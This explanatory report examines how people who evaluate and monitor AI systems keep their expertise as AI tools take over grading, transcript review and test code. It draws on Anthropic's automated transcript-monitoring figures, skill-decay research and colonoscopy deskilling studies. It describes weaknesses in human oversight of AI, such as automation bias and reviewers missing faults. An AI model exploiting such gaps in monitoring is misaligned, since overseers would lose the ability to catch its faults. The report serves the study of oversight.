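# How people who oversee AI systems keep their expertise when AI tools do much of the work

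## What do people who oversee AI systems do, and how much of it do AI tools now do?

Oversight staff evaluate, audit or review AI systems and their outputs. Some work for the companies that build the systems, others for outside bodies. Much of their work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Oversight staff increasingly use AI tools to write test code, grade answers, read logs and flag problems. This saves a great deal of time, but it also gives staff less of the practice that developed the judgement they need when a tool is wrong or unavailable.

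Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Deskilling is skill decay that results from handing the work to a tool. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. Almost no studies have tested oversight staff for any of these, and most of the evidence comes from people in related jobs, such as pilots, plant operators and software engineers.

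Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring and intervening. In their account, intervening requires an overseer to understand enough to recognise when action is needed and to have the power to act. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act can give overseers that power, but overseers have to bring the understanding themselves.

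### One evaluation result, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer tests its old and new models on the same 100 computer-security tasks. The old model completes 30 and the new one completes 22, so the team behind the new model concludes that it is no more dangerous than the old one. A reviewer has to decide whether to believe this.

She first checks whether the test's tasks measure the ability people worry about. A model might pass without that ability, for instance by finding the answer in a stray file, or fail despite having it. Then she reads the harness, the program that gives the model its tasks and tools and records whether it succeeded. She finds that it limits each task to ten minutes, and that nobody changed this limit when the new, slower model arrived.

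So she opens the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did during each task. Nine of the 78 failures stop mid-command at the ten-minute mark, when the model was apparently close to finishing. Those nine are little evidence of what the model can do. If all nine had succeeded, the new model would have scored 31.

The statistics also gave little support for calling the new model weaker, even before she corrected for the time limit. Both models took the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differed help show which is better. Suppose the new model failed 14 tasks that the old one passed, and passed 6 that the old one failed. If the two were equally able, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

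She must then judge how serious the problem is. A wrong time limit in one test is a nuisance, but if the same harness produced every security result at the company, the error may be a reason to delay the release. Finally, she writes a report on what she found, how sure she is and what she did not check. These steps are all routine, but the problem is easy to miss, because nine truncated transcripts look much like nine ordinary failures to anyone who has not read many of those.

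Competent people with the same evidence can disagree about how severe a problem is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Reporting findings can also be complicated. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. METR's staff had to tell readers how far the conclusions rested on material they could not show.

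### Which steps AI tools have entered

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, and much of it is about engineering or monitoring rather than evaluation in the strict sense, though these tasks overlap a good deal.

Grading is the clearest case of oversight work that AI tools now do. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how far it has automated its own work, describes a Claude model that decides whether a programming session succeeded. Another Claude judge compared researchers' decisions with a model's suggestions at 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it chose the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic's researchers realised that the judge might favour models, so they ran the same comparison on 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong. On these, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This sensible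 control shows that the judge doesn't favour models indiscriminately, but not how often it is wrong, since the same kind of judge marked both sets.

AI tools do more transcript reading, by volume, than any other oversight task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures for monitoring its internal AI agents. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which about one in every one to two million reaches a person by this route. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a one-off search on a similar scale, in which Anthropic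 flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and used its own models to help work out what had happened. No human staff could read at that rate, so the tools are doing work that would otherwise have been left undone rather than taking over work people used to do.

AI tools have taken over less of test design. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. For test code, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) provides the best evidence on daily habits. In this survey of the company's own staff, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day.

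The work left to people after such a handover can be unrewarding. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks an OpenAI model had given to written test answers. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

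| Step | Skill it takes | What AI tools now do |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test | Knowing what a task measures, and how a system could pass or fail it for the wrong reason | Agents designed the experiments in one safety project at Anthropic; people set the problem and the scoring |
| Write and debug its code | Programming, and a sense of what the harness ought to record | More than half of the staff surveyed by Anthropic debug with Claude daily |
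| Grade the answers | Subject knowledge, and applying one standard evenly | A Claude judge scores sessions at Anthropic; a model marked the answers in the workshops of Faas and colleagues |
| Read transcripts | Recognising an odd failure among ordinary ones | Automated systems flag about 100,000 a week at Anthropic, by the figures in Mint |
| Check the statistics | Knowing which comparisons the data can bear | Some staff at Anthropic have Claude analyse datasets and draw charts |
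| Judge severity | Knowing what a fault would lead to in use | The monitoring system that Mint describes decides which cases have priority for human review |
| Report | Stating a finding, its certainty and its gaps | Engineers at Anthropic use Claude for documentation |

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's staff survey asked people directly about using skills they might be losing to supervise an AI tool. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. It published the results that December. Respondents estimated they used Claude in 59% of their daily work (Anthropic's summary rounds this to 60%), up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Anthropic points out that some may have taken the phrase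 to mean no checking and others light checking. Under either reading, respondents used Claude heavily and still monitored its work.

The usage records show that people supervised Claude less closely over time. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. One respondent estimated that their work had shifted by 70% or more from writing code to reviewing and revising it.

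Engineers said they preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily verify. That is reasonable, but it depends on their having the skill to verify. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior might have and only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Several people said engineers used to build such experience by debugging hard faults by hand. They read a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fault, and so learned how the whole system worked. Engineers miss this learning when Claude goes straight to the fault.

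Anthropic calls the result a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which requires the coding skills that may atrophy through overuse. One respondent worried less about doing the tasks alone than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned the hard way what a right answer looks like, but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn this.

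Others were not worried. One admitted that their engineering skills were fading, but saw no need for them and expected to recover them if that changed. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will someday go back to the way it was. These replies are reasonable if the skill matters only for producing code, but much weaker if it also matters for checking code, because the engineer then already relies on it every day that the tool runs and might not notice losing it.

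The study doesn't show who is right, because it didn't test anyone's skill. Respondents gave their names, were answering their employer about its own product, and had to recall their habits from a year earlier. About half volunteered through posts on internal channels, which probably attracted people with strong views. The study is still decent evidence that staff get less practice and that some worry about it. Most respondents were not oversight staff, however. In Anthropic's breakdown of Claude Code use by team, the Alignment & Safety team stands out for front-end development (7.5% of its use), often to build charts of its data. This skill is peripheral to the team's work, so the team loses little expertise by getting help with it. But the breakdown covers programming tasks, so it doesn't show how much grading or transcript reading the team had handed over.

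### The 2026 figures

Anthropic has replaced the models in that study several times since, and its later figures, all self-reported, are much higher. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 80% counts lines merged to production, whereas the 90% or more that the company's leaders have cited includes scripts and experimental code. When chief executive Dario Amodei made an earlier 90% claim, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines closer to 50%. The higher figure may be the better guide for oversight staff, since a lot of test code is more like scripts and experiments than production software, but this is a guess because Anthropic does not report their code separately.

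One employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. It serves as an automated checker, a tool that flags possible errors for a human reviewer. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this checker would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers moved into reviewing as they wrote less code, and that work is now partly automated too.

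Anthropic published its broadest measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, where AI at least collaborates, and none had reached AL5. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26% is also not comparable with the survey's answers about full delegation, because a human still supervises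 the work that Claude leads. The percentage doesn't measure how much that supervisor can see.

### Bainbridge's argument

The engineers' worry dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. She starts with designers, who automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

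Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also depends on use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator takes over when something unusual is happening, and he then needs more skill than average.

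Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge points out that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The senior engineer at Anthropic who learned to do the work without AI tools is in the same position as those operators. She also notes that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If she is right, a very good AI tool harms its supervisor's skill more than one that often needs correcting.

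### Two meanings of "current"

The operator Bainbridge describes loses touch with a process that stays much the same while he is away from it. Oversight staff work with AI systems that change within months, so for them "keeping one's expertise current" can mean keeping up with those changes or keeping an old skill, such as reading a transcript without a summary or finding a fault in a harness.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that the best models score close to the maximum within months on evaluations meant to stay hard for years, so the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic's account gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. AI development may also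 be speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic now develops its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

A person can be skilled at the older work of oversight but badly out of date on new models, or the reverse. A reviewer who has checked short question-and-answer tests by hand for years may have lost none of her skill and still not know what to look for when a model works for hours and delegates to other agents. Her younger colleague may know the newest models well but never have debugged a harness alone. Of the staff in Anthropic's survey, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code, and some said it had sped up their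 learning, so the tool may well be helping them keep up even as it reduces their practice in the older skill. A review team that uses all its limited hours to maintain one kind of expertise will fall behind on the other. Reading raw transcripts from the newest model, without a summary, is probably one of the few exercises that helps with both.

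## How does a skill weaken when a tool does the work?

A reviewer who misses a fault she would once have caught may still have the skill to catch it. For example, the reviewer who noticed that nine transcripts stopped at a ten-minute limit is working, a year later, with an automated checker that goes through every transcript and flags the suspicious ones. After a colleague changes a setting in the harness, a dozen runs end early for a new reason. The checker flags none of them, and the reviewer approves the result.

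Her mistake could have five causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how organisations keep or lose the ability to check work without a tool, and it separates three of these causes: an expert may have lost competence, may not have followed the current situation, or may defer to the tool. The reviewer may also never have learned the skill, or may have mistaken the checker's results for her own ability and so seen no need to look harder. Testing her with the checker switched off would help to distinguish these causes.

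| What went wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| She has lost the skill (skill decay) | With the checker off and plenty of time, she misses faults of a kind she used to find |
| She never had the skill (never-skilling) | She misses them too, but has no earlier record of finding them |
| She had lost track of this evaluation (the out-of-the-loop problem) | She finds the fault once she has read her way back into the case |
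| She relied on the checker (automation bias) | She finds such faults with the checker off and misses them with it on |
| She overrated herself (overconfidence) | She predicts a much higher unaided score than she gets |

Several of these can happen at once. For instance, a reviewer who has lost some skill has more reason to defer to the checker, and deferring gives her even less practice.

### Skill decay

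Most of what psychologists know about how fast skills weaken comes from studies of people who learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test later. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 such results. For each, they calculated an effect size by subtracting the average score at the end of training from the average score after the break, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An effect size of −1 means that after the break, the average person scores about as well as someone who did better than only 16% of the group at the end of training.

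The loss was close to zero within a day of training. After more than a year, the effect was −1.27 in their results table and −1.4 in their abstract. They also write that by then the average participant performed at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which sounds like a small loss. They probably meant that about 92% of freshly trained people would do better than that participant, which is what an effect of −1.4 implies.

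*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) covers far more studies, from 457 sources, but includes only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Tatel fitted a straight line to the results to predict the loss after a break of any length. The table compares these predictions, for performance scored on accuracy, with the averages that Arthur and colleagues found for skills of all kinds.

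| Time without practice | All skills: average effect (number of results) | Movement skills: predicted effect at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.27 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.29 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.32 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.48 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.72 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.18 |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.12 (at two years) |

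The averages for all skills rise and fall unevenly over time because each period contains different studies of different tasks, and few of the studies lasted long. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on older studies of movement skills alone, the first week's loss in accuracy was only −0.13, smaller than the loss for all skills. This may be because the knowledge part of a skill fades within days and the movement part over months, although the two reviews also drew on different sets of studies. If that explanation is right, the figures for all skills are the better guide to a reviewer's work, which involves almost no skilled movement.

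Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and much larger losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). Reading transcripts is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most, so it is in the category with larger losses in both comparisons. However, Arthur and colleagues didn't focus on perceptual skills, such as telling an odd transcript from an ordinary one, and suggested that these might fade at a different rate.

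Studies disagree on whether a fixed procedure, such as a checklist for inspecting a harness, fades faster than an open-ended skill such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found smaller losses on fixed procedures, but most of the cognitive tasks in their sample were open-ended, which may account for the difference. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found larger losses on fixed procedures. In Tatel's data, the distinction made no difference to accuracy.

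Tatel's estimates imply that accuracy falls by a further 0.08 standard deviations with each month of little or no use. Someone who finished training at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 61st after nine to twelve months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), the published version of this work, compares the loss with what people had gained from training. People lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. If reviewing skill declines similarly, a reviewer could keep her old pace for months after her accuracy had slipped, and neither she nor her manager would have an obvious reason to worry.

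A manager can't use these figures to predict how much skill a particular reviewer will lose. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in Tatel's accuracy results. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data in the 1998 review, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial ones. The people in the 1998 review had also stopped practicing completely, and Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which participants rehearsed the task mentally. A reviewer with a checker still reads flagged transcripts every day, so she will probably lose skill more slowly than these people did, and mostly in the parts of the job that the flagged cases don't exercise.

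Practice reverses skill decay, at least in part. People relearn so quickly that Tatel and Ackerman warn researchers to separate what participants retained from what they relearned during the test. Even occasional practice seems to help. In studies where people had a few chances to perform the task during the break, their accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. Because this compares separate studies, other differences between them may partly explain the slower decline.

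Studies of working professionals also show skills declining, but almost all of them come from medicine. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. Most found that competence fell over time, and practice or refresher training was among the main influences on how much people kept. The paper also called for more research on the best interval between refreshers. So people who review AI output can counter skill decay by regularly doing the task without the checker, but nobody yet knows how often they should do it.

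### Never-skilling

Suppose the same reviewer had joined after the company adopted the checker. She would have spent her first years ruling on flagged cases, and might never have read enough ordinary failures to recognise an odd one. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes this problem, never-skilling, from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks sound. For example, the reviewer might have wrongly concluded from patterns in the checker's output that a short transcript means the model gave up.

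In never-skilling, a person starts without a skill and doesn't learn it because a tool does the work she would have learned from. Her ability doesn't decline, but every month she falls further behind where she would have been. Her results may look good throughout. A refresher course won't help much, because she never learned the skill. She needs the original training, which will probably take about as long as it would have in her first year.

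The distinction also affects how to read research on AI tools, because evidence about how people form a skill can't substitute for evidence about how they lose one, or vice versa. Gan and Gan treat an experiment with programmers learning a new library as evidence about how skills form, and a study of doctors performing colonoscopies as closer to evidence about the loss of a skill already held.

Vlasblom and colleagues' review included 23 studies with enough data to reconstruct how skill declined over time. In these studies, novices who did not practise after their initial training lost skill faster than novices who did, and faster than participants with mixed or little experience. A reviewer who hands the work to a tool after a little training may therefore lose her skill sooner than a senior colleague would, and she has less of it to begin with.

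Trainers have long believed that the best way to protect a skill is overlearning, which means continuing to practice after first getting the task right. If someone needs ten attempts to reach an error-free performance, five more would be 50% overlearning. Arthur and colleagues report that earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on retention, and that a 1992 meta-analysis had found a moderate benefit. Their own analysis found only a weak benefit, but this is poor evidence against overlearning because only 30 of their results included any information on it, and the amounts varied little. For a new reviewer, overlearning would mean auditing several more evaluations by hand after the first one she gets completely right.

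Spreading practice out also helps. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found that people who practised with gaps between sessions outperformed those who practised in one block by 0.46 standard deviations. The size of the advantage depended on the task. A newcomer would probably learn more from ten audits over ten weeks than from ten in one week, though nobody has tested this with AI evaluations.

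The setting may matter more than either. In the 1998 review, people who took the later test in the same conditions as their training lost 0.94 standard deviations, and people who took it in different conditions lost 2.07. Only four results fell into the second group, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Still, it is a reason for caution about a reviewer who has only learned with the checker's flags on her screen, because when the checker fails, she has to work without its help and in conditions different from those she learned in.

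### Losing the current picture

The reviewer may still have all her old skill but not know what is happening in this evaluation. She has not read any of this week's transcripts, so she doesn't know how long a typical run lasts or that a colleague changed the harness. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, and studied what happened after the system failed. They also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on at that moment. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing, following the system's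 decisions rather than working out their own. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had when working with the system.

Participants in an experiment like this hardly have time to forget a skill, so their slower decisions probably come from losing track of the current situation, which can happen within a single session. A person also recovers from this much faster than from losing a skill, because she only has to catch up with the case. But catching up on a large evaluation might take days that she doesn't have before a release.

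General practice can't supply knowledge of the specific work under review. A reviewer who audited last month's evaluation by hand is a better auditor as a result, but she still knows nothing about this month's. She needs either time to catch up before she decides or an active part in the work while the tool runs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the second option in terms of intermediate levels of automation, which leave part of the task to the operator.

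*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis experiment with 30 people, compared two ways of keeping a person involved in a simulated control task by varying what the automation did and how time was divided between manual and automated control. The division of time had little effect on awareness and performance compared with the level of automation. If the same is true of transcript review, one day a week without the checker would help the reviewer keep her skill but do little to help her understand the evaluations she handles on the other four days.

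### Automation bias

In this version the reviewer has the skill and knows the evaluation well. She opened one of the shortened transcripts, saw that the checker hadn't flagged it, and moved on. Automation bias includes this kind of omission as well as accepting a tool's wrong advice. It can affect her from the first day she uses the checker, and it doesn't have to weaken her skill permanently. If the checker were off, she would look properly and find the fault, but the bias could return when it came back on.

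Some deference is reasonable if a checker misses very few faults, because rereading everything it passes would waste a reviewer's time. The bias is relying on the checker more than its accuracy on this kind of fault justifies. After a change to the harness, she may have no way of knowing how accurate the checker is on such faults.

In a 2010 review of research on automated aids, Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also missed problems when an aid failed to flag them, and followed the aid's incorrect advice. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, neither training nor instructions had prevented these errors. Some training might still reduce them, but this is a good reason not to rely on a warning or a course.

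Practice may leave the bias untouched because it makes the reviewer better at finding faults in the transcripts she examines, while the bias mostly limits how many she examines. Suppose she finds 80% of the faults in transcripts she examines carefully, but examines only 10% of those the checker has passed. She will find 8% of the faults the checker missed. If months of practice raise her skill from 80% to 90%, she will find 9%. If her skill stays at 80% but she examines 30% of the passed transcripts, she will find 24%.

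The remedy therefore has to change what she does while the checker is running. She might have to record her own judgement before she sees the flags, or examine a random sample of what the checker has passed. Either would at least make her search some transcripts she would otherwise skip. Practice could still help a little if it gave her the confidence to disagree with the checker, but a reviewer who does well with the checker off may not do equally well with it on.

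### Overconfidence

Finally, the reviewer may have approved the result because her record was excellent. She and the checker had found nearly every known fault for a year, and she took much of the credit.

She would learn very little about her own ability from her results with the checker. Suppose the checker finds 90% of faults and she finds half of the rest, so that together they find 95%. If her skill then falls until she finds only a fifth of the rest, they still find 92%, a difference she would hardly notice. But if she is equally good at finding every kind of fault, the share of faults she would find alone has dropped from 50% to 20%. Gan and Gan make the same point about learning, that a single measurement taken while the tool is helping cannot show whether the person is gaining skill or missing the chance to.

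People misjudge their own ability even without using a tool. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students who worked with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98% overestimated how well they had done. They also cite a study in which 80 student teams reported confidence of 71 to 86%, while faculty rated their diagnostic accuracy at 23 to 74%. Team discussion of the case narrowed the gap but did not close it. These were novices, and experienced reviewers may judge themselves more accurately. But Tsim and colleagues also cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors and stayed just as confident.

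Overconfidence can grow with every good result, and it can begin before the reviewer has lost any skill. It is probably the quickest of the five problems to correct, because she has to revise a belief rather than rebuild an ability. She could predict her score on a set of transcripts, review them without the checker, and compare her prediction with her actual score. This would not restore a lost skill, but it might persuade her that she needs practice, since few people ask for training in something they believe they already do well.

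## What has been measured in people who work with AI tools?

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that AI tools would erode their skills. People judge their own ability poorly, so testing them with the tool switched off gives better evidence of skill loss than asking whether they worry about it.

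Researchers have run such tests on programmers and on doctors who look for growths in the bowel. None of these tests involved oversight staff. The doctors are most like oversight staff, because they are experienced and search a long stream of mostly normal images for rare abnormalities while an automated checker marks whatever looks suspicious. They had the skill before the tool arrived, so a fall in their unaided performance could be skill decay. The programmers were doing something new to them, so their results bear on never-skilling and on how well people understand work that a tool did for them.

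### Colonoscopy before and after an AI detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detectors mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

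Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that installed an AI detector in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. After installation, the date of the examination determined whether the detector was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the detector.

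Before installation, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After installation, with the detector off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

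The doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths, although these were too rare for a firm conclusion. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. When they found at least one adenoma in a patient, they found about 1.9 on average, as many as before, so the change was in how often they found any.

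### Other explanations for the fall

Differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Those in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. When Budzyń and colleagues split the patients by age and sex, detection fell by 6.7 to 8.1 percentage points in all four groups except men aged 60 or over, so age and sex are unlikely to explain the whole fall. A bigger gap in the data is that the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were examined.

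The doctors were also seeing a different mix of patients, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since they had lost their screening work. The time they spent withdrawing the camera would probably show whether they were rushing, but the researchers had no data on it.

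In the later period, doctors using the AI detector found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This makes it more plausible that changes in patients or workload affected the results, since something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the detector. Doctors may have lost skill and the detector only partly compensated, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study could not separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of similar centres that took on the same kind of new patients in the same months without AI.

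Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost skill. They knew when the detector was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. The doctors in Poland had also kept practising, doing nearly half of their later examinations without the detector. The movement skills in Tatel and Ackerman's data faded over many months, so it would be surprising if people with decades of experience who were still practising lost a lot of skill in three months, but their attention or effort could change that fast.

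A few doctors account for much of the fall. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, including a fall of 12.1 points from 39.7% at one centre. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the high scorers fell most, but it explains the fall across all 19 doctors less well, since nobody had selected them for their good results.

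In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the result. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that the doctors might have redirected their attention rather than lost ability. In a reply printed with that letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical studies to find out whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, also concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

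### Two studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial came closer to the study that the Polish researchers had asked for, and one of them, Yuichi Mori, worked on both. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had a detector, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 examinations. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, so this measure doesn't depend on a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

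| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The less experienced ones found more with the detector on, but the difference between their first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. Their unadjusted average was still somewhat higher in the last phase than in the first, but it leaned towards the better performers, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase and all three had below-average rates at the start. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but the result gives little support to the idea that AI teaches or that it deskills.

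For the experienced doctors, the trial's confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, from 28% to 23%. That limit corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.76, a smaller fall than the 0.69 that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, so taken at face value the trial is evidence against a loss as large as the one in Poland. However, the two teams measured different things, and a doctor who began to overlook adenomas of 2 or 3 mm would do worse only on the Polish measure. Both results could be right if doctors were missing more of the smallest growths but about as many of the larger ones as before. The Norwegian trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over those years could have hidden a small loss.

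The longest study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years after it put AI detectors in half of its examination rooms. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection over time with a running total that rises when a doctor does better than a set standard and falls when the doctor does worse. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more continued to improve, and those who had started lower stayed about the same.

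*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the detector. It also attributed the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which cannot be right because that study included no inexperienced doctors.

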